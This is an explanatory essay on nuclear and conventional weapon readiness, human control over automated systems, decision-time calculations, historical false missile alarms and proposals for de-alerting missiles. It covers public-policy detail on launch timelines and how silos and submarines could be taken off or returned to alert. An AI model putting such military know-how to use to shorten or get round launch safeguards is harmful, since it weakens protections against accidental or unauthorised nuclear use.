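# Readiness levels and human control over military AI systems under time pressure

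## What do readiness and human control mean for a weapon system?

A weapon's readiness level, or alert status, measures how soon after an order a crew can use it. Some nuclear missiles can be launched within minutes, while other warheads are stored in depots, away from anything that could carry them. Human control describes which steps between noticing a target and firing at it a person performs, which ones a machine performs, and whether anyone can still interrupt the machine.

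Readiness and human control are connected when time is short. If satellites report incoming missiles, someone has to judge whether the report is true and choose a response while it can still make a difference. Detection, assessment, communication and launching the response each take up part of the warning period, and the time left for judgement is the decision time. This is minutes for a nuclear attack and seconds for a missile approaching a ship.

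### Three separate settings

How much of that time a person gets, and what they can do with it, depend on readiness (how soon the weapon can fire), automation (what the machine does by itself) and authority (who may order or permit its use). A few cases show that these three vary independently, so a weapon on high alert need not be largely automatic.

A US land-based nuclear missile on alert is at very high readiness, but authority to launch it is very narrow. Its crew can launch it within minutes, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), only the president has the authority to order a launch or rescind the order. Blair (2020), a former missile crew member, calls this authority "unfettered" in *Loose cannons*. Machines detect an attack and carry the messages, but the president decides whether to launch.

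A warhead in storage is at the other end of the readiness scale. Crews must fetch it and mount it on a missile or aircraft before anyone can use it. Two warheads stored in the same way may still differ in who is able to fire them once a crisis begins. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, classifies nuclear states by when they give lower-level commanders the ability to fire. Under assertive control, leaders keep that ability to themselves until late in a crisis. Under conditional control, they keep the weapons' components separate in peacetime, but early in a crisis they assemble the weapons, remove the technical locks and pass the ability to use them down the chain of command.

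Arceneaux also distinguishes the ability to use a weapon from the authority to use it. Crews that hold assembled weapons without locks can fire them at any time, with or without permission. Permissive action links are meant to prevent this. They are coded devices that keep a weapon from arming until it receives the right code.

The third case is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against missiles. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, explained to Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that an operator facing too many incoming missiles can switch on an algorithm, which then targets and hits them. The gun is as ready as any weapon can be, and it does the selecting and firing itself, yet the person who turns this on is an operator and not a head of government. With the algorithm off, the same gun on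 the same ship is a much less automatic weapon. (The standing orders that limit such an operator belong to the later discussion of weapons that act in seconds.)

Readiness and human control are separate settings, but they affect each other. A state that fears it will have too little time to respond can raise readiness, automate some of the steps, or pre-delegate, which means authorising a subordinate or a machine in advance to use force under stated conditions. All three save time, but automation and pre-delegation do so by taking a judgement away from the person who would otherwise have made it.

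### Measuring readiness

The best-known alert scale is the American DEFCON (defense readiness condition) system, which dates from 1959. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the United States and Canada agreed on five levels after communication mix-ups in a joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes a Joint Chiefs of Staff memo that called for a "uniform system of progressive readiness" to give subordinate commands clear direction.

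Lower DEFCON numbers mean higher readiness. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes five levels. DEFCON 5 is normal peacetime readiness, and DEFCON 4 adds intelligence collection and stronger security. DEFCON 3 puts forces above normal readiness, DEFCON 2 raises readiness further, and DEFCON 1 is the maximum. Two emergency conditions, separate from the five levels, are for responding to an actual or imminent attack. Commands can be at different levels. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 while most other US commands went to DEFCON 3.

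DEFCON is better understood as an instruction to US forces than as the gauge of danger that popular accounts often describe, because raising the level sets off scripted plans. It also does not measure how quickly weapons can be launched. The general descriptions of the levels do not specify times, and some missiles can be ready to fire at short notice even when DEFCON is near the peacetime end of its scale.

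"Notice to fire" is a more direct measure. In the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), written for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain stated that its submarines on patrol are at "several days' notice to fire" and that this lengthens the decision-making timeline. Only the prime minister can authorise use. American missile submarines can launch in minutes, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The two allies have similar submarines and each gives launch authority to one person, yet they have chosen readiness levels that differ by days. SIPRI adds that Britain's practice of not aiming its missiles at anyone in peacetime adds almost no delay, because a crew could load target coordinates in moments. Any delay therefore comes from the notice period. Britain declared that period in March 2025. The UK Government's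 *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a guide of August 2026, repeats the rule on the prime minister's authority but gives no notice period.

De-alerting is a reversible change, usually physical, that lengthens the time needed to use a weapon. One form is de-mating, in which crews store warheads apart from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them. Re-alerting undoes the change.

### Warning, launch and the system in between

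Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is made up of the sensors, links, people and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and let them order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. States define the term differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the US definition includes infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and the direction and management of forces, whereas in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. A promise to keep AI out of NC3, or to keep humans in charge of it, could therefore cover more in one country than in another. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), reporting on a workshop of fifty specialists, also found no common standards for how well these systems should perform.

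A state's plan for responding to a warning matters as much as how it receives one. Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded. Some writers use "launch under attack" to mean the same thing, while others use it for a launch based on stronger evidence. The alternative is ride-out, in which a state absorbs the attack before deciding whether and how to retaliate. Ride-out depends on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that the state expects to survive the attack and still be able to use in retaliation.

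Launch on warning requires high readiness, and the flight time of the attacker's missiles sets its deadline. Ride-out removes that deadline but requires forces and a command system that can still function after the first explosions. The Hudson Institute notes that the United States and Russia both maintain forces they could launch before an incoming attack lands. Having this capability does not oblige either country to use it. Blair would nonetheless remove launch on warning from the president's options and put the effort into a command system robust enough to support retaliation after an attack.

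### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's place in a "loop" of detection, decision and firing. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without a person's approval, and no one can intervene.

The first two arrangements allow the same human judgement when there is time for it. If the person takes too long to decide, the weapon does not fire when that person is in the loop, but it does when they are on the loop.

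Whether a human is "in the loop" also depends on which step the phrase refers to. Horowitz gives the example of a radar-homing missile. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches the missile, which flies some distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch, but nobody supervises the missile after that, and the radar it finds might be on the roof of a school.

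States have not agreed on what these terms mean. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but little clarity about which actions that covers. In its 2025 posture statement, US Strategic Command promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use (reproduced in Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). This formula is fairly broad, since it includes the information reaching the president as well as the order going out.

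The American position is less steady for conventional targeting. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new text contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The future arrangement is close to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

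### Rules, learned models and language models

Automated weapons long predate the current interest in AI. In the simplest form, rule-based automation, engineers specify the conditions under which the machine acts. Such a system is normally deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Missile early warning has long worked this way. According to Mishra and Reiner, rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data and passes the result to human operators for validation. The Phalanx is also rule-based. Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have used automated weapons since the early 1980s, mostly with rule-based software.

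Planners of nuclear systems have preferred software whose reasoning they can inspect and predict, but such software can still be wrong. In 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American missile attack.

In machine learning, engineers supply examples, and the software derives a pattern from them that it applies to new cases. Deep learning does this with neural networks of many layers, and it has made software far better at recognising objects in images or signals in noise. But even the engineers may be unable to explain why a particular input led to a particular output, which Su and colleagues discuss as the "black box" problem. An operator who has two minutes to question a warning is unlikely to work out why the system produced it.

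Large language models learn from very large amounts of text and can summarise, answer questions and propose plans across many subjects, but that breadth is of doubtful use inside a weapon. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, that software running on a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded functions. They add that a language model would greatly increase the testing needed to show that the weapon works. Such models are more likely to be used by the staff who prepare decisions.

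These categories overlap. Mishra and Reiner list expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's judgement) among the deterministic kinds, but elsewhere describe them as improving with experience. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in 2019 that no clear technical line separates automated from autonomous systems, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Asking what a system does without a person is usually more informative than asking whether it contains AI.

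### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision-support system sorts information, proposes targets or recommends actions to a person who decides. Horowitz and Kahn stress the difference. In their account, a military operation starts with the decision to undertake it, moves to a targeting process in which staff choose what to strike, and ends with the use of particular weapons against those targets. Decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used, is used in the targeting process. They argue that this software is not a weapon, and that the weapon that carries out the strike may or may not be autonomous.

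International negotiators have recently made this boundary somewhat less clear. On 4 September 2026 the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons agreed by consensus on a characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It covers weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, so a weather station feeding data to a missile battery would not count. The final wording dropped that requirement and depends on capability instead. Read literally, it might cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. The group's chair maintained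 that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts it.

The functional distinction is still worth keeping because the two kinds of system affect a person's time differently. An autonomous weapon can fire before anyone has judged the particular target. Decision-support software formally leaves that judgement to a person, but it shapes what they see and how many proposals they receive in an hour.

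### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear forces must always launch their weapons when the proper authority orders it and never launch them otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Scott Sagan as writing that political authorities had in effect asked the US military commands "to do the impossible", since they wanted forces able to strike at any moment of the year and under every conceivable circumstance.

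The two demands conflict because measures that serve one tend to weaken the other. Arceneaux gives an example in each direction. If leaders pre-delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons, the force can respond faster, but fewer people can stop a mistake from causing a launch. If they insist on close oversight, unwanted use becomes less likely, but the response takes longer and an enemy has a better chance of destroying the weapons or killing the leaders first. Like pre-delegation, high readiness makes the force more likely to work but somewhat less protected against accident and unauthorised use.

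A state gives up much more by making its missiles slower to launch if they sit in known silos than if they are on a submarine that an enemy cannot find. This helps to explain how Britain can claim both that its deterrent is credible and that its missiles are at several days' notice to fire.

The "never" half of Feaver's dilemma rules out accidents and unauthorised launches, but not a launch that the right person orders for a bad reason. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) argues that modernised American systems should put more weight on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise employment", as well as on control and on preventing accidents. A president who believes a false warning and orders a launch satisfies both halves of the dilemma, because the order is valid and the missiles work. Enough decision time to find out that the warning is false might prevent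 that launch.

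## How much time is there to decide?

A simple subtraction gives the decision time:

decision time = warning period − (detection + assessment + convening and briefing the leader + sending the order + launch)

The warning period runs from the enemy's launch until a response would come too late. For missiles in silos, it ends when the first enemy warheads arrive.

### A land-based missile attack

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American response minute by minute, with the first Russian warheads landing after 27 minutes.

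| Step | Minutes used |
|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 |
| Warning crews assess it | 3 |
| Officers reach and brief the president | 6 |
| President's identity check, drafting and sending the order | 3 |
| Crews check the order and fire all the missiles | 7 |
| Total | 20 |

The president therefore has seven minutes to decide, from the tenth minute to the seventeenth. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and ten other senior advisers and commanders should be on the line by then, but Blair notes that they sometimes fail to join in time and that they speak only if the president asks for their views. Ground radars first pick up the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. A president who waited until the fifteenth minute for this second kind of evidence would have two minutes left.

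Other published estimates are both higher and lower than Blair's. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* gives at most 12 minutes, and probably much less. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, also give 12 minutes, but both papers took that number from Global Zero, the disarmament group that Blair co-founded.

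The estimates differ mainly because they allow different amounts of time for the fixed steps. Brown and Lewis give two minutes for launching land-based missiles, but War on the Rocks reports that planners wanted at least five. Blair allows seven because he counts the crews' checks and the five minutes it takes for the whole salvo to leave. The Union of Concerned Scientists allows three minutes for detection, up to four for assessment and one for the briefing. That would leave 22 of the 30 minutes, so its upper limit of 12 minutes for the decision implies that about ten more are needed for senior officers to confer, reach the president, send the order and launch. Lewis's estimate of decision time is low partly because he also deducts the time needed to rule out a false alarm.

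Assessment is the step most likely to overrun. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, warning crews in two American false alarms reportedly took eight minutes to sort through confusing data and lost their posts for taking so long. If assessment takes eight minutes instead of three in Blair's budget, the president has two minutes left instead of seven. The low estimate is therefore more realistic for an ambiguous warning, while the high one fits an attack that is obvious from the start.

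This deadline applies to the silo-based missiles. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing after 35 to 40 minutes, when Russian warheads have already landed. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, points out that a president can always choose to wait, though in some circumstances this could leave the country worse off. One danger is that the president dies before acting, in which case the Carnegie Endowment expects that it would be very difficult to get a usable order from a successor.

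### Submarines and flatter flight paths

A submarine can fire from much closer. If we ignore air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the engines burn, a missile's flight time is

T = √(2R × tan θ / g)

where R is the range, θ is the launch angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a range of 2,000 km and the most economical angle, 45 degrees, T is about 640 seconds, or just under 11 minutes. Blair's fixed steps take 20 minutes, so the budget is about nine minutes short. Even if the president chose an option the moment the briefing ended, the first American missile would leave its silo 15 minutes after the attack began.

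A depressed trajectory, which is flatter than the usual path, increases the shortfall. At a launch angle of 20 degrees, the same formula gives about 385 seconds, a little over six minutes. The missile needs about a quarter more speed to cover the same distance, so an attacker may have to reduce the missile's payload or bring the submarine closer.

American officials reached a similar conclusion in 1981. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes a Defense Department report on a case in which attacks on the command system began only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the sea. The report's analysts found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order, even with US forces already on high alert.

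Soviet submarine missiles of the mid-1970s were not accurate enough to destroy silos, but they posed a more immediate danger to leaders and communications. When an attack would arrive before leaders could decide and act, somewhat quicker staff work will not make up the difference, and a state must rely on forces and successors that survive or on authority it has delegated in advance.

### A missile approaching a ship

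For a warship, the curve of the Earth sets the limit. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, and the ship's radar cannot see it until it comes over the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which this happens is approximately

d = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 m above the water can see a missile at 5 m from about 28 km away. At 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. At 1,000 m/s it arrives in 28 seconds.

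The crew cannot use all of this time to decide. Suppose, for illustration, that they want to destroy the missile at least 5 km away, that their interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, and that detection, tracking and launch take another 15 seconds. The slower missile covers the last 5 km in 17 seconds, so the crew has 92 − 17 − 5 − 15 = 55 seconds to decide. The faster one covers it in 5 seconds, so they have 28 − 5 − 5 − 15 = 3 seconds.

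Nobody has to find and brief a head of government, so two of the longest steps in the nuclear timeline almost disappear, but the faster missile still leaves no real opportunity to question what the radar shows. How well an operator could use the 55 seconds depends on what else needs attention. Raising the radar gives much more time. An aircraft at 1,000 m could detect the same missile from about 140 km, nearly eight minutes away at the slower speed.

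### Hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound, as long-range ballistic missiles have for decades. The newer boost-glide weapons follow a different path. A rocket carries a glider to high altitude, and the glider then descends, flies much lower than a ballistic warhead and can change course.

Satellites can still detect the hot exhaust of the rocket that launches a glider, so the first warning need not come later, but radar confirmation does. By the horizon formula, a radar 20 m above the ground could see a glider at 40 km altitude from about 840 km away. At 5 km/s, the glider would arrive less than three minutes later, whereas in Blair's timeline radar confirms a ballistic attack at least 12 minutes before arrival. Unless another radar is earlier along the glider's path, the president would have to decide on satellite evidence alone. Because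 the glider can turn, it is also harder to tell whether it is heading for missile silos or the capital.

At sea, a faster missile can give more warning than a slower one if it flies higher. A missile flying at 20 km altitude and 2,000 m/s crosses a ship's radar horizon about 600 km away. If the radar is powerful enough to detect it there, the crew has five minutes' warning, more than three times what the slow sea-skimmer allows. Speed reduces warning time most when the missile also flies low or starts nearby.

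A slow weapon leaves even less time to decide if nobody detects it. Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles, fired from submarines off the American coast, would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no warning time.

### False alarms

The assessment step exists because warnings are sometimes wrong. Declassified memoranda from 1979 and 1980 show how American officers learned this, and the memoranda correct several popular stories.

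At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. He had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer decided against a higher-level conference because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom noted that the switchboard could have connected the president instantly, but the data were too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

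On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a mass attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A test scenario had entered the live display, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed something was wrong, because satellites and radars were working normally and detected no attack. Brown wrote that a conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident there was no attack, and that the test data ran for three minutes.

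*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that software for testing NORAD's computers had inexplicably moved into the regular warning display, although the usual explanation is that someone loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD (1980) investigated for four months, and its commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Ten fighters did take off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. But Brown told Carter that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but his account, unlike Kimball's, was written at the time.

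Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, tells a more dramatic story in his memoirs. Brzezinski told Gates that Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and had called again to say it was a false alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter. The National Security Archive put this call on 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, also placed it in 1980, but included the exercise tape, which belongs to the 1979 alarm. Because its date is unsettled, the call is weak evidence for how either alarm unfolded.

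In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown traced three further alarms to one component of NORAD's computer system. The first, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. The second, on 3 June, lasted about 30 minutes. Routine messages should have reported "000" missiles launched, but twos replaced some of the zeros, so commanders read that 2 and then 200 submarine missiles were coming. Bomber crews started their engines, but the warning sensors showed nothing unusual and commanders called off further action.

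Engineers changed the program to catch a repeat of the error, but it did not immediately recognise a similar one on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews again started their engines, while the emergency command aircraft stayed where it was. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

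In November and June, the fault was in the computers that processed and passed on warnings, so officers could detect it by checking the sensors. A false alarm is harder to detect when the sensor itself is wrong. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and that he had distrusted the new system. Ground radars found nothing, and by most accounts the uncertainty lasted about 15 minutes. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

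Petrov's job was to judge and report the warning, and others would decide whether to launch. Some retellings wrongly say he refused to fire Soviet missiles. The case rests largely on the recollections of Petrov and other officers, so his reasoning and the exact timings are less certain than the American record.

The Norwegian alarm of January 1995 began with a real rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Russian operators eventually saw from its trajectory that it was no threat. The alarm is usually said to have lasted several minutes. Brown and Lewis write that aides brought President Yeltsin the suitcase used for nuclear command. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, goes further and describes a commander-in-chief opening his briefcase to prepare for possible retaliation. Neither account establishes how close Russia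 came to a launch, since Ford relies on a general history and Brown and Lewis write that the Russian mistake was "reportedly" made.

A real launch had also caused concern in March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that launches from the Kurile Islands were not unusual, but that one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. When a launch is real, operators cannot rule it out by checking a second sensor, so they need time to see where the rocket is going.

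Brown took considerable reassurance from the November alarm because people had overridden a computer's mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less optimistic, arguing that the same errors could have turned out worse during a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, when officers would have been readier to believe them. The American cases support Brown on the value of independent sensors, but they do not refute Sagan's argument because none occurred during a direct military confrontation with Moscow.

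### How launch on warning entered the war plan

Odom had particular reason to be disturbed by the call of 3 October 1979, because two days earlier planners had added a "launch under attack" option for the Minuteman land-based missiles to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the US nuclear war plan.

The idea of launching on warning was about twenty years old when it became a formal option. In a 1959 briefing, collected by the National Security Archive, the scientist Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that early detection could let the United States launch its missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. Radars gave about 15 minutes' warning from the early 1960s, and satellites raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes in the following decade. In 1962 the Air Force told President Kennedy that it would be able to launch its first twenty Minuteman missiles in thirty seconds. Blair recalled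 practising launch on warning a hundred times with his Minuteman crew between 1972 and 1974, years before the formal option existed.

Supporters wanted to protect the silos from increasingly accurate Soviet missiles. They also hoped to deter an attack, since Soviet planners could not be sure that the silos they hit would still contain missiles. Harold Brown made this case in 1970, before he became defense secretary, and supported the option once in office.

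Officials had objected to launch on warning from the beginning. In 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council questioned whether the United States should ever launch missiles on a warning system's information alone, because nobody could recall the missiles. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, although he expected only about one false alarm a year from the new satellites. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary who worried a great deal about Soviet strength, said launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he thought the vulnerability of Minuteman missiles might force Washington into it.

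A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence but rejected it as a substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. The president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide very quickly. The analysts agreed that a president could decide within minutes to retaliate, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

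Odom criticized the targets as well as the warning. The new option targeted some conventional military sites and Soviet silos that would already be empty. If the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, the first explosions could destroy many of the American warheads that followed. Odom wanted Brzezinski to ask Brown to withdraw the option, but his memorandum probably got no further than Brzezinski.

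During the 1980s, planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option. President Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning ruled out relying on launch on warning "in an irrevocable manner", but it also required keeping Soviet planners uncertain about what the United States would do.

Presidents do not have to use the option to launch under attack, but having it may still add to the pressure to decide quickly. General Lee Butler, who headed Strategic Air Command in the early 1990s, said that planners had built a process that powerfully biased the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised keeping American missiles on high alert when they were candidates, but neither ended the practice in office. In 2013, according to Brown and Lewis, the Obama administration directed the Pentagon to examine ways of reducing the role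 of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

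## How do lower readiness and separated components add time?

Lower readiness adds time by lengthening the last step of the launch sequence. In Blair's timeline for a land-based missile attack, the first warheads land after 27 minutes, and the fixed steps, including the launch, take 20. Suppose technicians must also visit a missile before anyone can fire it, and the quickest visit takes two and a half hours. The fixed steps would then take 170 minutes, 143 more than the warheads take to land, so no missile could leave its silo in time, however quickly the president decided.

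A force cannot launch on warning if re-alerting it takes longer than the attacker's missiles take to arrive. A three-hour delay prevents a launch on a false alarm as well as a three-week delay would, since none of the false alarms described earlier lasted much longer than half an hour.

Leaders then have to decide either after riding out the attack or during the preceding crisis, when they have hours or days to choose whether to re-alert. But once crews have re-alerted the missiles, launch on warning is possible again. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argues that an accidental nuclear war is most likely to follow an erroneous warning in an international crisis, and that such a crisis might well lead governments to re-alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists would therefore also remove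 the rapid-launch options from American war plans, leaving no reason to put the missiles back on alert. De-alerting could also affect crisis stability, because rivals might race each other to re-alert. *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006) argues that even transparent and verifiable de-alerting is more likely to raise the danger than to lower it.

### Changing the plans but not the weapons

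In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, saw little military significance in this, because commanders could reverse it as easily as a British crew could. A Russian missile launched by accident with no target in its computer would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, accepted de-targeting for much the same reason, judging that it had "no deterrent or war fighting impact" (quoted in Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012, *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*).

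A policy of not launching on warning also leaves the hardware unchanged, but it does deal with false alarms. In *No Launch on Warning*, Phillips describes how it might work. When officers think a warning could be real, they order the missile crews to prepare and contact the president. The president decides in advance whether to retaliate if the attack turns out to be real, and headquarters sends the silos perhaps half of the launch code. Sensors near cities and military bases report any nuclear explosion. If they report one at the predicted time, headquarters sends the rest of the code. If nothing explodes, the crews stand down.

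The president still has only minutes to choose a response under this procedure, but a false alarm cannot cause a launch because no warhead arrives. The missiles remain as ready as before, so the procedure does not reduce the risk of an unauthorised launch.

Phillips expects retaliation to begin within about a minute of the first explosion. This may be true of the first missiles, but in Blair's timeline the whole salvo needs five minutes to leave the silos, so the attacker would probably destroy some missiles before they launched. A president could also reverse the policy instantly by executive order. Phillips considers this an advantage, because the old policy could return if a first strike became a real threat again. But it is also the policy's main weakness, because a frightened president could drop it during a warning.

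Planners can make procedural changes harder to undo. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair recommends deleting the options for prompt launch and massive attack from the war plans and de-targeting the missiles more thoroughly. He estimates that crews would then need many hours to re-target the missiles, and that returning to the old procedures would take many days.

NATO's fighter-bombers in Europe had a much longer procedural delay. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, the alliance lowered their nuclear readiness from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. The delay came from NATO no longer requiring its units to be ready sooner. The distance between bomb and aircraft had little to do with it, because the bombs stayed at the air bases, in vaults a few metres below the aircraft.

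### Safety switches in the silos

Every American Minuteman missile already has a switch that maintenance workers use to protect themselves while they are in the silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) proposes taking the missiles off alert by leaving this switch in the safe position. A worker turns a key and pulls out a locking pin, which opens a circuit so that a launch command can no longer ignite the first-stage motor. Officers in the launch control centre, several miles away, can still monitor the missile but cannot fire it.

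To re-alert the missile, two maintenance workers and two guards have to return to the silo. They identify themselves to the launch centre by telephone, receive the combination for the entry hatch, wait an hour for a security plug to open, climb down and reset the switch. Blair allows one hour for preparation and travel, 1.5 hours at each silo and 0.15 hours between silos. He assumes two teams for each group of ten missiles, so each team has five silos to visit:

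1 + (5 × 1.5) + (4 × 0.15) = 9.1 hours

The first missiles would be ready after 2.5 hours and the whole force after about nine. With only one team per group, readying the whole force would take about 17 hours.

Strategic Command gave a much longer estimate in 1994, stating that changing the alert status of 580 missiles would take about four days. In 1991, crews had needed no more than two days to switch off 450 older Minuteman missiles. These differences matter a good deal to a government that wants to return its missiles to alert during a crisis, but they do not matter for false warnings, because even the shortest delay is five times the flight time of a Russian missile.

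The switch also protects against unauthorised remote commands. In October 2010 a launch control centre at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly an hour because someone had installed a circuit card incorrectly. Blair, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, was mainly concerned that the launch centres could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised launch attempt during that time. If technicians had already set the switches to safe, such an attempt could have worked only if someone had entered the silos.

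If the silo missiles were switched off, American submarines could still fire within 15 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts this because an enemy cannot find the submarines, so a president would be under no pressure to launch their missiles on warning of an attack. Blair and colleagues also wanted submarines to need at least 24 hours before they could fire.

There are several ways to delay a launch from missile submarines. In 1997 about half of the American missile submarines at sea were on "modified alert" while travelling to their stations. Their crews would have needed about 18 hours to reach full alert, with jobs such as removing the flood plates from the launch tubes, and the navy could have left them in that condition. Blair also proposes sending submarines on patrol without inverters, special electronic devices for the missile tubes. He estimates that this step and the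 silo switches together would add about 24 hours for most of the force. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* suggests patrolling out of range of the targets, although this becomes harder when missiles carry fewer warheads and can therefore fly further.

### Blocked lids and missing parts

Satellites can see an obstacle on a silo lid but not a switch inside the silo. The simplest proposal in *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety* is to put heavy objects on American and Russian silo lids and remove the explosive charges that blow the lids off before a launch. *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* proposes covering each silo with 20 metres of earth, which nearby bulldozers would need some hours to clear. Sensors on the heap could signal every minute or so that nobody had disturbed it. Some Russian lids open with high-pressure gas, and if crews removed the gas generator, they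 would need a large crane to raise the lid.

The Cooperative Monitoring Center's *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* counts added effort as well as added time. When a lid is blocked, the effort itself helps prevent an unauthorized launch, because anyone attempting one would need heavy machinery, people to operate it and several uninterrupted hours in the open. A government could lengthen the delay by keeping the bulldozers far away.

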